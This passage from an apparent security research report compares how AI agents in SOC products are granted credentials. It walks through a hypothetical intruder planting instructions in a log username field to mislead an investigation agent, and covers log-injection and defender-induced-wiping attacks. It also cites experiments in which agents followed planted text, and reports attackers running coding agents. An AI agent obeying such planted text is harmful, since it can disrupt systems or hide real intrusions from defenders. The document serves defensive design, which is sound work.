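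Analysts can also change the email agent's verdicts by teaching it. Anyone with at least the agent's permissions can correct a classification and have the agent store the reason as a lesson for similar emails. Only a Security Administrator can reject a lesson. The analyst must explicitly choose to teach the agent and can preview how the agent has interpreted the feedback. The software then checks the lesson for relevance and for conflicts with earlier lessons. None of these steps establishes that the lesson is true, so an analyst who believed the fake invoice could teach the agent to trust similar ones.

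### AWS Security Incident Response

AWS's Security Incident Response service monitors a customer's cloud accounts, opens cases and gives access to AWS's response team. In November 2025, AWS added an investigative agent to the service (AWS, 2025). When a case opens, the agent asks the person who submitted it for missing details, such as the time of the event, and then gathers evidence. Existing customers didn't have to configure anything. According to AWS, the agent starts automatically on each new case.

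Its permissions come from two roles:

- It collects evidence through the AWS Support service-linked role, which AWS creates in every customer's account for its support tools. This role gives the agent access to CloudTrail (the log of requests made in the account), permission settings, details of virtual servers, and costs.
- It works on cases through a role that belongs to the service. AWS lists what the agent may do there, which is to view cases and comments, update a case's metadata and post its results as a comment.

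The published permissions do not let the agent change the customer's servers or accounts, but its report may recommend drastic steps, which a person must decide whether to take. In AWS's example of a leaked access key, the suggested steps are deleting the key, removing a new role and terminating servers.

The agent both reads and writes comments in the case file, so a false note from one investigation could carry over to the next. AWS's response team can also build on the agent's work, so a cover story the agent repeated could reach the people who decide on containment.

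Containment is off by default, and AWS's *Contain* describes two steps to enable it. The customer first creates roles that give the service the necessary permissions, in one account or across the whole organisation. The customer then states a preference, for instance through a support case:

| Preference | What AWS may contain without asking |
|---|---|
| Approval Required (default) | Nothing, so the customer authorises each case |
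| Contain Confirmed | Resources confirmed to be compromised |
| Contain Suspected | Resources that AWS's engineers think are very likely compromised |

A customer who creates the roles but sets no preference still gets case-by-case approval, which is a sound default. A preference set for one account overrides the organisation-wide preference. A company could therefore keep approval mandatory for the account that holds its backups, but if it lets the owners of other accounts set preferences, they could loosen a strict organisation-wide rule for those accounts.

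An optional setting weakens the separation between the investigation and containment roles. AWS's *CloudFormation templates* provides two templates for creating the containment roles, "Containment only" and "Containment with EC2 Triage" (EC2 is AWS's virtual-server service). According to *CloudFormation StackSets の操作*, from the Japanese edition of AWS's user guide, the second template adds an investigation policy to the containment role. The service can then run commands on virtual servers through Systems Manager while it investigates.

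Like the script tools discussed earlier, those commands run with the highest permissions on the machine. One role would then hold both containment rights and the right to run commands. AWS doesn't say that the investigative agent uses this role, and its launch post names only the Support role for gathering evidence. A customer who wants to keep the two functions apart should still choose the containment-only template.

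AWS itself can also widen the permissions. The two roles that belong to the service, one for cases and one for triage, use policies that AWS writes and customers can't edit. AWS adds permissions when it launches features, doesn't remove them, and applies each change to every customer who has the role. Its dated log shows how the policies have grown:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The service starts, with one role to identify member accounts and one for triage |
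| June 2025 | The triage role may update and delete filters in GuardDuty, AWS's threat-detection service |
| November 2025 | The service's role gains the case permissions that the AI agent uses |
| March 2026 | The triage role may change GuardDuty's detector settings, start malware scans, and create rules that act automatically on findings in another AWS security service |
| April 2026 | Two policies for customers' staff no longer require a second login factor, and one of them now covers every action in the service |

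The triage role filters alerts before the investigative agent starts work. AWS describes this filtering as automatic but doesn't say that a language model does it. GuardDuty's filters can archive findings, so permission to edit the filters has some of the same effect as permission to close alerts. In March 2026, AWS added a filter permission that covers only filters with the service's own tag, which should protect filters that customers wrote. Even so, a customer who reviewed and approved the triage role in December 2024 would have a considerably more powerful role by spring 2026 without doing anything.

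### GuardDuty's investigation agent

AWS announced a second investigator in June 2026 and published a walkthrough in July, according to InfoQ's *AWS Launches Amazon GuardDuty Investigation Agent to Automate Threat Triage*. AWS's *GuardDuty Investigation (Preview)* explains that a customer has to enable the agent. The agent then examines a GuardDuty finding, up to 90 days of related activity and the affected resources. It returns a risk level, a confidence level, a summary, and recommended actions with the commands to carry them out.

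AWS lets an organisation's administrator account start investigations for itself and its member accounts, while member accounts can only view results about themselves. AWS lists the three permissions a person needs to start and read investigations, but doesn't name the identity the agent uses to read the data. The documentation doesn't describe any way for the agent to change anything.

A person starts an investigation with a text prompt of up to 2,048 characters, which a model uses to decide what to examine. InfoQ's example prompt includes a note that a particular address belongs to an internal VPN gateway. Such a note helps when an analyst writes it. But customers can also start investigations automatically, and if a pipeline copied log fields into the prompt, an intruder could write the note.

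InfoQ reports that an engineer can also call this investigator from Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop program, or from another agent, using their existing AWS credentials. The connection uses MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard way to give a model access to tools. InfoQ notes that this raises questions about which identity ran the investigation, whether the calling agent now holds 90 days of security telemetry, and how long the transcript is kept.

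The calling agent's credentials may matter more than any of these. If that agent can change the AWS account, it can run the command that the report supplies with its diagnosis. Pasquini and colleagues' agents accepted false diagnoses along with the attached fixes, and an engineer's agent might do the same with a report influenced by planted text. The investigator's lack of write access wouldn't stop the command, because it would run with the engineer's credential.

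A playbook shouldn't act on the risk level alone. AWS's sample result, which only illustrates the format, has a risk level of "Critical" and high confidence but includes a note that no live resources are compromised. A playbook that isolated machines on every "Critical" result would do so even in this case.

During the preview, each account can start ten investigations a day and 100 in total. According to InfoQ, this quota suits manual triage but is too small for automated response. If a company started an investigation for every finding, an attacker could use up the daily quota with ten decoys.

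### CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI

CrowdStrike calls the agents in its Falcon security platform Charlotte AI. Most of the public material about their permissions is marketing, but it shows how the product has changed. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025) covered the launch of an agent that sorts alerts. Customers could set the confidence level it had to reach and use automated workflows to control what happened next. In April 2025, CrowdStrike described a workflow that used the triage result and the company's policies to determine whether to contain a device. Later that year, CrowdStrike's data sheet *Charlotte AI* listed AgentWorks, a tool for building custom agents, as "coming soon".

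According to CrowdStrike's product page *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default, and its prebuilt agents only produce information, summaries and recommendations. Actions that affect the customer's systems need "explicit configuration and approval" by an authorised member of the security team. Customers can also set actions to run without a person, so the team doesn't necessarily approve each one. Somebody might approve an isolation workflow once, and it could then isolate machines for months.

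How far investigation and response are separated therefore depends on the customer's workflow. If the workflow isolates any host that the triage agent labels malicious with high confidence, the model's output effectively determines the target, even though ordinary software sends the command. The customer would have to add its own check that the host is in the incident record.

CrowdStrike advertises over 98% accuracy for the triage agent, measured as agreement with the decisions of CrowdStrike's own analysts. The data sheet also claims savings of more than 40 hours a week, at an estimated five minutes per alert. Forty hours would be 480 alerts, so a 2% disagreement rate would mean about ten disputed verdicts a week. CrowdStrike doesn't say whether the comparison included planted text.

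According to the data sheet, access rules keep Charlotte AI's actions in line with the user's permissions. That is clear enough when an analyst types a request, but neither the data sheet nor the product page specifies whose permissions apply when an alert starts a workflow without an analyst.

CrowdStrike also publishes an MCP server, which lets customers connect their own agents to Falcon. According to its technical documentation, a customer creates an API client, which is an identity for a program, and chooses which kinds of data the client may read or write. The server uses that client's ID and secret for every call. The server also has a read-only switch, which is off in CrowdStrike's sample settings.

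The permissions that CrowdStrike's server can use have grown over successive releases. In an earlier version, the hosts module needed only read access, but CrowdStrike's *Hosts* now lists both read and write. A later release includes write access to custom detection rules, which might let an agent weaken the rules that raise alerts. CrowdStrike's *Module Overview* lists write access to cases, cloud security policies and the definitions of Charlotte AI agents. Each module has its own list of permissions, so a customer doesn't have to grant them all.

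A SOC that connects an investigation agent through this server should give the API client read access only and turn on the read-only switch. The switch is a setting in the server's own software, whereas Falcon enforces the client's permissions regardless of how the server is configured. A response agent or playbook should have a separate client, because agents that share one server and one secret share every permission, regardless of their prompts.

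The server also has no authentication by default when it runs over HTTP, according to a copy of CrowdStrike's instructions on TypingMind. If an administrator opens it to the network without requiring a key, anyone who can reach it can use the customer's CrowdStrike credentials. An intruder on FIN-112 might then be able to send requests with the SOC's authority, without stealing a password or fooling an agent. The sample settings keep the server on the local machine, and the instructions explain how to require a key.

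### Palo Alto Networks' Cortex

In Palo Alto Networks' Cortex products, Agentic Assistant agents can use only the actions assigned to them, and only if the user's existing permissions allow those actions (*Agentic Assistant security*). For example, a user who isn't allowed to isolate an endpoint can't use an agent to do it (*Agentic Assistant role-based access control*).

Limiting an agent to its user's permissions stops a junior analyst from gaining power through it, but doesn't protect a senior analyst from a confused deputy attack. Suppose an analyst who can isolate any host asks an agent to investigate FIN-112. If the agent can also isolate hosts, it reads the intruder's message while it has the analyst's authority to isolate BKP-01. AppOmni's demonstration against ServiceNow worked in much the same way, because the agents used an administrator's permissions.

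Approval is the main protection against this. Palo Alto Networks says that sensitive actions always need the user's explicit approval. Its *Agentic Assistant security*, in the version for the company's SOC platform, Cortex XSIAM, describes these as actions "marked as sensitive". An action that isolates a host but lacks the mark would presumably run without approval. Some non-administrators can create and edit actions, so a customer should check that every containment action has the mark, including those its own staff wrote.

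The permission to interact with agents also lets users manage script development through an agent called Automation Engineer. A SOC that grants this permission only so analysts can ask questions may therefore also give them an agent that helps write scripts. Whether analysts could run those scripts depends on their other permissions.

The audit record is better than the one a shared service account would leave, because it names the agent that ran each action and the user who invoked it. This helps an analyst find out whose authority an agent used.

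AWS borrows a user's identity more safely in a tool for operations staff. *Security in CloudWatch investigations* explains that, by default, an investigation uses the permissions of the user's current session but reads telemetry with read-only permissions, so an administrator can start one without giving the agent administrator rights. Cortex could apply the same rule to investigations and request the analyst's full permissions only when somebody approves an action.

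### Read-only connectors

Some companies hire an outside provider, such as Red Canary, to watch their telemetry. Red Canary now calls this service Zscaler MDR (managed detection and response) in its documentation. Red Canary's *AWS Integration FAQ* lists the AWS permissions the provider needs and the reason for each. Some are AWS's read-only policies for GuardDuty findings, the organisation's structure and an index of its resources. Others let the provider list databases and storage areas for licensing, or read its own role's policies when the connection fails.

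These permissions belong to a data connector, and the reasons given for them don't involve AI agents, but they would still limit one. If the provider used a language model to examine the findings, planted text could lead it to a false verdict, but nobody could use the listed read-only policies to isolate a server. Containment would need another credential, which the customer could refuse to grant, so this limit would not depend on trusting the provider's prompts or software.

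### Patterns across the products

| Product | Identity | Reads | Can change | Default | Who can widen it | Separate response credential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Alert Triage Agent | Dedicated identity or existing user account | Alerts, incidents, reported emails | Alert verdicts and status | Off until set up | Security Administrator | Yes with a dedicated identity, otherwise depends on the account |
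| Security Incident Response agent | Roles that AWS manages | Cloud logs, permissions, servers, costs, cases | Case metadata and comments | On for each new case, with containment off | AWS, and the customer for containment | Yes, but one template adds command rights for investigation to the containment role |
| GuardDuty Investigation | Not stated | Findings, related activity, affected resources | Nothing listed | Off | Not stated | It has no response function |
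| Charlotte AI | User's permissions in chat, not stated for workflows | Falcon data and connected sources | Whatever customers configure | No automated response | Customer's security team | Depends on the workflow |
| Falcon MCP server | One API client | Whatever the client's permissions cover | Whatever the client's permissions cover | Read-only switch off | Whoever manages the client | Only if the customer creates two clients |
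| Cortex Agentic Assistant | The user's permissions | What the user may read | What the user and the assigned actions allow | Approval for sensitive actions | Administrators and users who manage actions | No |
| Red Canary's AWS connector | Role for the provider | Findings and lists of resources | Nothing among the permissions described | Read-only | Customer | Yes, response needs another credential |

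The identity an agent runs under determines the most damage it can do. A dedicated identity has a fixed limit that an administrator can inspect before any incident. A vendor-managed role also has a limit, but the vendor can raise it. With a borrowed identity, the limit depends on who is asking, so the same question about a log can be harmless from a trainee and dangerous from the head of the SOC. SOCs often assign their most senior people to the hardest incidents, which are also the ones where a capable intruder is most likely to have planted text.

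Vendors treat isolating a machine as dangerous and closing an alert as routine. Microsoft's agent resolves false alarms without asking, and the Azure SRE Agent can close alerts even at its read-only level. AWS requires two separate steps before any containment. This ranking makes sense if mistakes are random, since a wrongly closed alert may do less harm than an offline server. But an intruder who wants to stay unnoticed would rather have the agent close the alert.

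The documented permission models for these products limit access by role, user, account or type of action. None includes a credential for one action in one incident. A customer who wants to limit permissions to a single incident has to build that, for example with a gateway in front of the vendor's console.

### Tests, flaws and settings

Documentation can't show how customers have configured these products. Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity, but its documentation doesn't show how many companies connected an old administrator's account because it was quicker. Nor does documentation show what confidence level Charlotte AI's customers choose, how often they mark containment actions as sensitive, or whether anybody reads the alerts an agent has closed. Even a company's own security team may not know which user account somebody connected a year ago, but it can find out from the role assignments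 and audit logs, which are better evidence than the vendor's description.

Independent tests of how these products handle text planted by an attacker are hard to find. InfoQ reports that Sena Yakut, a cloud security architect, tried GuardDuty's investigator on sample findings, and it rated the test resources low risk, as she expected. She still wants a person to validate the results before anyone acts on them. Her trial is weak evidence of how the investigator would handle logs that an attacker had written to.

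The closest disclosed flaws are in two neighbouring products, Gemini Cloud Assist and ServiceNow's Now Assist. According to InfoQ, Google also offers Gemini-assisted investigation in its Security Operations product. Google patched the Cloud Assist flaw for every customer, while ServiceNow treated the behaviour in Now Assist as a matter of settings, which each customer has to change.

Most of the weak points in these SOC products resemble the ServiceNow case. Connecting a powerful user account, choosing the template that adds command rights, and leaving an MCP server's read-only switch off are all documented options. Vendors have little reason to patch them, so they will probably remain until each customer finds them.

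## How much can a successful injection achieve under each arrangement?

A successful injection can achieve at most what the misled agent's credentials allow, plus whatever a person or another agent does on that agent's advice. To compare designs, we can assume that the intruder's message always works, so that any model that reads it reports or requests exactly what the intruder wants. Willison recommends this assumption. It lets us compare how much damage one success can do without considering how often attacks succeed, which varies a lot between models.

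The company in the FIN-112 example could choose among six arrangements:

1. One agent reads the telemetry and holds administrator credentials.
2. The same agent also has rules in its prompt, such as never to follow instructions found in a log.
3. An investigation agent writes free-text findings, and a response agent with the administrator credentials acts on them.
4. An investigation agent fills in typed fields. The response agent's credential permits only isolating a host and revoking an account's login sessions, but it works on every host and account.
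5. An investigation agent fills in typed fields, and a playbook carries out each approved proposal with a credential for one action on one target in the incident record.
6. A read-only agent writes a report, and analysts decide what to do and act with their own credentials.

The fourth arrangement leaves out the incident scope so that the effect of the allowlist can be seen separately.

### Counting what the credentials accept

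One way to compare the arrangements is to count action-target pairs. Isolating BKP-01 and releasing it count as two pairs. The figures below are illustrative, since the company is invented and a real endpoint console would offer more actions.

| Actions the credentials permit | Targets | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate, release or run a script on a host; disable, enable or revoke the sessions of an account | All 4,000 hosts and 5,000 accounts | 3 × 4,000 + 3 × 5,000 = 27,000 |
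| Isolate a host; revoke an account's sessions | All hosts and accounts | 4,000 + 5,000 = 9,000 |
| All six actions | FIN-112 and m.osei | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Isolate a host; revoke an account's sessions | FIN-112 and m.osei | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Shortening the list of actions removes two thirds of the pairs, while limiting the targets to one incident divides the total by 4,500. The allowlist still matters because the four pairs it removes, out of six, include releasing FIN-112 and running a script on it. An intruder who has only the accountant's rights on FIN-112 could gain full control of the machine through a script that runs with the highest permissions.

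The short list also limits the response. Revoking sessions signs the intruder out of m.osei but leaves the password unchanged, so they can sign in again until an analyst resets it. If the company adds disabling accounts to the list, the count for all targets rises from 9,000 to 14,000, but the count within the incident rises only from 2 to 3, a modest increase for a more effective response.

### Why the pairs are not equally harmful

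The count treats every pair alike, but a few pairs would cause most of the damage. Suppose 3,800 of the company's hosts are laptops with one user each. Isolating a laptop for an hour makes one person lose an hour of work. Isolating the server they all need to sign in could waste up to 3,800 hours, as much as isolating every laptop. Removing the pair for that server could therefore protect the company more than removing a thousand laptop pairs.

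The figure of 27,000 understates what the administrator credentials allow, because it counts running a script on the directory server as a single pair. One such script could change every account, which is equivalent to thousands of other pairs.

The damage also depends on the timing and number of actions. Revoking r.lind's sessions once is a nuisance, but revoking them every minute keeps the head of IT from working on the incident. Isolating two servers that back each other up stops the service, even though isolating only one may do no harm.

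Microsoft Defender makes a similar distinction between targets. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025), an April post on a Microsoft blog, announced extended containment for critical assets. According to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities*, administrators can use containment based on a device's role to protect critical systems. A SOC that wanted a better measure than the plain count could likewise group its hosts by role and estimate the damage from losing each group.

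### The FIN-112 message under the six arrangements

Under the first arrangement, the agent carries out all the instructions in the intruder's message. It isolates BKP-01, disables r.lind and closes the incident. A more ambitious intruder could instruct it to run a script on every host. A model that spots the attack may still do part of what the intruder wants. Shah saw Gemini 2.5 Pro notice a suspicious planted command, remove the address that would have received stolen data, and run the rest, which would have changed a setting in a live system.

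Adding rules to the prompt leaves the limit at 27,000 pairs, because the console still accepts the same requests. The rules only change how often a model makes a bad request, and the effect depends on the model. Shayoni and colleagues found that, with the same safety rules in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B still took unsafe actions in 63.75% of attacks and Llama3.1-8B in 3.75%. A SOC that switched models could therefore lose most of its protection even if it kept the same rules.

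Splitting the agent in two also leaves the maximum damage unchanged if findings pass between the agents as free text, because the response agent can still reach every host and account. The split does make an injection less likely to succeed, as Cheng and Tsao found.

Typed findings and the allowlist lower the limit to 9,000. The intruder can no longer get a host released, an account enabled or a script run. But without an incident scope, a false finding that BKP-01 is compromised is enough to get it isolated. The response agent can now only sign out the head of IT's account, r.lind.

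With a playbook and credentials scoped to the incident, BKP-01 is out of reach, and the two remaining pairs give four possible outcomes:

| FIN-112 isolated? | Sessions of m.osei revoked? | What the intruder keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The password, until somebody resets it |
| Yes | No | The accountant's mail and files |
| No | Yes | The workstation and the copying |
| No | No | Everything |

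Because the intruder controls both, a successful injection in this incident can delay or prevent the right actions but can't add a harmful one. If the alert had been a false alarm, the same two pairs would let an attacker interrupt one innocent accountant's work.

The read-only agent has no pairs, but the analysts still hold credentials for 27,000, and one who believes the report could isolate BKP-01 by hand. An analyst can also phone the accountant to check the story. The sixth arrangement isn't simply safer than the fifth, because it depends on a person's judgment and has no cap on what a misled person can do. The fifth has a cap, but nobody to notice that the story makes no sense. The company could combine them by having analysts use the same issuer for routine containment and keep the broad credentials for emergencies.

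### The comparison in one table

In the table below, unauthorised change means altering a system in a way that helps the attacker, such as running a script or releasing a host. Disruption means preventing staff from using their own systems. Disclosure means confidential data reaches someone who shouldn't have it, and a missed attack is a real attack that the SOC doesn't act on.

E marks a harm that researchers have produced in an experiment with a comparable agent. A marks a result inferred from how the parts work. The extent of a harm given in a cell, such as "any host", always follows from what the credentials allow.

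| Arrangement | Pairs accepted | Unauthorised change | Disruption | Disclosure | Missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all credentials | 27,000 | Any script on any host (E) | Any host or account (E) | Secrets the agent reads (E), files that a script can open (A) | Yes (E) |
| Same agent, rules in prompt | 27,000 | Same extent, usually less often (E) | Same extent (A) | Little improvement (E) | Less often (E) |
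| Two agents, free-text findings | 27,000 | Any script on any host, if the request survives the handoff (E) | Any host or account (A) | Records that one agent gets another to copy (E) | Yes (E) |
| Two agents, typed findings, allowlist | 9,000 | None outside the two actions (A) | Any host, any account's sessions (A) | Through the investigator's lookups (E) | Yes (E) |
| Playbook, incident-scoped credentials | 2 | None outside the two actions (A) | FIN-112 and m.osei only (A) | Through the investigator's lookups (E) | Yes (E) |
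| Read-only agent, people act | 0 for the agent | Only what a misled analyst does (A) | Only what a misled analyst does (A) | Through the investigator's lookups (E) | If the analyst believes the report (A) |

The experiments mostly record failed attacks, and the limits in the lower rows rest on argument. This is less worrying than it sounds because a console that rejects every credential for the wrong host does so however persuasive the planted text is, whereas an experiment with no successful attacks leaves open the possibility that a better attack would work. The argument assumes that the console's check has no fault and that the incident record is correct. The closest experiment to the fifth row is Shayoni and colleagues' test of a change-record check, which did not use incident records.

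The E marks in the last column also need cautious reading, because Pandey and Bhujang, and later Canale, misled models that gave verdicts with no response agent attached. The same kind of model gives the verdict in each of the first five rows, so the result should carry over, but none of these experiments compared the six arrangements.

The disclosure column improves much less than the two before it. Removing scripts closes one route, but limits on the response side don't affect the investigator's lookups. Blocking the investigator's outgoing connections would help equally in all six rows.

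### Induced containment

In induced containment, an attacker gets the defender to cut off its own systems, as when the intruder in the example gets the company to isolate BKP-01. The attack works against any automated response. Documented cases go back well before language models, and most are demonstrations by researchers.

The closest early parallel to a planted username involves Fail2ban, a program that reads a server's login records and blocks addresses that fail to log in too often. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2006-6929* (2006), an attacker could attempt a login with a name that contained somebody else's address, and Fail2ban would block that address. Cid (2007), in *Remote log injection on DenyHosts, Fail2ban and BlockHosts*, reported that this program and two similar ones were still open to such attacks. dcid.me's *Log injection*, his longer article, explains the attack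 on DenyHosts:

1. The attacker connects to the SSH server. Instead of the expected version number, they send a sentence that imitates the server's own notice about refusing a login by the user root from a given address.
2. The server rejects the connection. It writes a log line that quotes the attacker's sentence and ends with the attacker's real address.
3. DenyHosts looks for the notice anywhere in the line, finds it inside the quotation, and takes the address from there.
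4. After five such lines, the default threshold, DenyHosts blocks the address the attacker chose.

Cid then put the word "all" where the address should be. DenyHosts copied it into the server's list of blocked addresses, where it means everybody, and nobody could reach the SSH service. The word also got past the whitelist of addresses that DenyHosts was never supposed to block. The company's protected-asset list could fail in the same way if a proposal were allowed to name a group, because "all workstations" isn't on a list of individual machines. A policy check that accepts only one inventory number per proposal avoids this.

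The DenyHosts fix added one character to the search pattern, so the program accepts the notice only at the end of a line, where the server puts its own text. The developers of Fail2ban and BlockHosts also patched their programs. But someone replying to Cid on the Full Disclosure mailing list called such software "fundamentally flawed", partly because even an unprivileged local user can usually write anything to the logs. GCVE's *CVE-2013-2178* (2013) gives that view some support. It records that remote attackers could again make Fail2ban block addresses of their choice, this time with text in a web request.

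None of these programs contained a language model. Ordinary code with a poorly written search pattern treated the attacker's text as the server's, and the company's detection rules could have the same flaw.

An attacker can also trigger the defence with real hostile activity instead of forged text. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) describes a paper by Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. Defender's automatic attack disruption feature contains an attack without human action once it detects one with enough confidence. Enriquez built a laboratory network with 18 user accounts and imitated a human intruder working through several of them. Defender disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which locked everyone out of the domain.

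The laboratory was small, and a company with 5,000 accounts would not necessarily lose all of them. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can exploit these features if nobody has configured them, and could delay a response by disrupting administrators' accounts. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper. It advises customers to keep the feature on and exclude particular users, devices or addresses where necessary.

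This result affects the count of two pairs. If the detection rules add every host that shows hostile activity to the incident, an intruder who openly attacks 200 machines from FIN-112 raises the count from 2 to 202. Most intruders would rather not attract that much attention, but a vandal might not mind, nor might a ransomware group that is ready to encrypt files and wants the administrators locked out first.

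The same trick does much more damage when the automated response destroys data. In *EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish*, Bar and Cohen (2023) shortened the text that Microsoft Defender would treat as malware to 15 characters. They sent it to a Windows web server in the user-agent field of a request. The server wrote it to its log, and Defender deleted the log file. Slides from the Black Hat security conference (2024) show a visitor registering on a website with text like this as a username, the site saving it to its database, and Defender deleting the whole database.

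Microsoft's April 2023 fix stopped some of the attacks, including the one on databases. Bar and Cohen found that others still worked, and Microsoft judged these to be moderate problems that it might fix later. Techzine's *Vulnerability in Windows Defender leads to data loss* also reports that attackers could still exploit the tools after the patches. Kaspersky, whose Linux product had the same weakness, planned improvements but issued no patch. Bar and Cohen's employer sells attack simulations, but two vendors took the findings seriously enough to respond. Endpoint products that relied on machine learning, including CrowdStrike's, were not vulnerable to this attack, so a fixed rule isn't always harder to fool than a learned one.

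A related flaw shows why a credential should name its target precisely. Dark Reading's *For Cyberattackers, Popular EDR Tools Can Turn into Destructive Data Wipers* reports that Or Yair, a researcher at the same company, could manipulate six of the 11 endpoint products he tested into erasing data. Bar and Cohen explain that a product checked one file and then deleted another because the attacker made a switch between the two steps. In a SOC, a network address could similarly pass from one computer to another between the policy check and the action. The credential for FIN-112 names host 1187, an identifier that stays with the computer when its address changes.

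Microsoft's newest containment feature has several of the limits that these cases call for. iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that Defender's automatic isolation, still in preview in May 2026, applies to one incident, lifts after a set time and is aimed at employees' workstations. It presumably would not isolate servers like BKP-01. Microsoft also lets customers exclude named accounts from automated containment. The company in these cases could exclude r.lind, at the risk that an intruder uses that account to avoid containment.

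### Induced inaction

In the opposite attack, induced inaction, the attacker gets the defender to do nothing about a real intrusion. Limits on writing don't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need the agent to write anything. The message in the username field succeeds completely if the investigation agent reports that FIN-112 is running an approved test, whether the response side accepts two pairs or none.

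An attacker can also cause inaction by inducing containment. By 2002, some intrusion detection systems had begun to block attackers automatically. Larsen and Haile warned in *Understanding IDS Active Response Mechanisms* (2002) that anyone with a basic knowledge of network protocols could evade the blocking, or use it to knock the network offline so often that the administrator had to switch the blocking off. The attacker then faces no automated response. A company that loses BKP-01 to a false isolation twice in a month may well switch off its automated response too.

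Even correct containment can distract a SOC. CSO Online recounts an incident that Enriquez observed in the spring of 2025, when an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes Defender disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise that Defender had done this, so they took the restrictions for signs of an intruder spreading through the network and called in the security leadership. An attacker who understood this could trigger containment in one office to keep the analysts busy while attacking another. The SOC can at least log every automated action in the incident record under the name of the playbook that took it.

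The two attacks call for opposite design choices. Suppose the company uses two signals to decide whether to contain a host: a detection rule in ordinary code and the investigation agent's verdict. It can contain the host when either signal supports it, or only when both do.

| When to contain | What an attacker must do to induce containment | What an attacker must do to induce inaction |
|---|---|---|
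| Either signal is enough | Trigger the rule or mislead the agent | Avoid the rule and mislead the agent |
| Both signals must agree | Trigger the rule and mislead the agent | Avoid the rule or mislead the agent |

No choice is best for every host, so the decision should depend on how much harm each mistake would do. If FIN-112 is wrongly isolated, one accountant loses an afternoon of work, but a missed intrusion could lose the company its financial records, so either signal should be enough to isolate it. In the example, the alert about the foreign sign-in and the copying would be enough to isolate the workstation, whatever the agent concluded about an approved test. For BKP-01, the company should require both signals and an analyst's approval, because a wrong isolation would do serious harm and an attacker has an obvious motive to cause one.

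This works only if the rule fires, and rules cover the kinds of attack that somebody anticipated. Companies buy investigation agents partly to find the others. Where the agent's verdict is the only signal, a cover story that fools the agent is enough to keep the intruder in place, and the SOC can at best have people recheck some of the incidents the agent closes.

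## Does the separation slow containment too much?

The separation adds only seconds to containment if ordinary code handles most of the extra steps. The long delays come from waiting for a person to approve an action, and a SOC can avoid that wait for some actions by approving them in advance. How much any delay matters depends on how fast intruders move.

### How fast do intruders move?

Breakout time, the best-known measure of an intruder's speed, is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they compromise to a second one. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security’s breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives the average in CrowdStrike's 2018 report as 1 hour and 58 minutes.

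Some of the most alarming figures about attack speed describe unusual cases. Palo Alto Networks' *Adversaries leverage AI to accelerate attacks, exploiting identity weakness and enterprise complexity* reports that the fastest attacks took 72 minutes to get from first access to data theft. Kutscher (2026) reports in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, found a median of 22 seconds between a break-in and the moment the first criminal group handed its access to a second, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The first group now often installs the second group's malware during the break-in, so the handover takes no extra work. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that such handovers occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

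Other reports found much slower intrusions. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, in which intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the Microsoft software that holds a company's accounts. Huntress (2026) measured an average of 20 hours from first access to full deployment of ransomware, up from 17 hours in 2024. It attributes the rise to intruders spending longer stealing data before encrypting anything, and to slower handovers between groups, whereas Mandiant found that handovers had become faster.

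| From first access to | Typical time | Fastest reported | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second computer | 29 minutes (average) | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| An attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) | Not given | Sophos |
| Ransomware deployment | 20 hours (average) | Not given | Huntress |
| Data theft | About 79 hours | 72 minutes | Sophos (typical), Palo Alto Networks (fastest) |

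All of these companies sell detection or response services, so they benefit when customers worry about speed. The SANS Institute also points out that each company's statistics reflect its own cases. For example, 84% of the organisations in Sophos's data had fewer than 1,000 employees. Sophos found that intruders stayed for a median of three days, while Mandiant found 14, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant's cases include espionage, where the median was 122 days.

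In Sophos's cases, attackers stole data 1.87 hours before anyone detected them. Faster containment wouldn't have saved that data, and earlier detection would have helped more.

### Attackers that use AI agents

Columbus describes four attackers whom CrowdStrike traced between May and August 2026. All four used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One of them compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. At one organisation, the attacker's agent switched tactics 29 seconds after a security control blocked it. Seventeen minutes later it had taken five password hashes (scrambled copies of passwords) from a domain controller, a server that runs the Windows directory.

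Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that such agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, while human attackers issue dozens. In July 2026, Amazon recorded an agent completing an attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. The target was a honeypot, a decoy set up to be attacked, so the result doesn't show how long the same agent would need against a defended company. CrowdStrike could study the four attackers because they had left their tools in publicly readable folders, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

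Reports on 2025 disagree about how much AI contributed to attacks. CrowdStrike reported an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, and Palo Alto Networks attributes the speed of the fastest attacks partly to AI. But Sophos confirmed only one use of generative AI by an attacker in its work that year, and Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. The 2026 evidence suggests that AI now matters more. By October, CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many agent-run intrusions in the second half of 2026 as in the whole first half. Coker (2026) reports Microsoft's warning that AI has cut the time attackers need after a break-in to minutes. Better detection could explain part of CrowdStrike's increase, but a SOC that plans around the 2025 medians will probably face faster attackers than it planned for.

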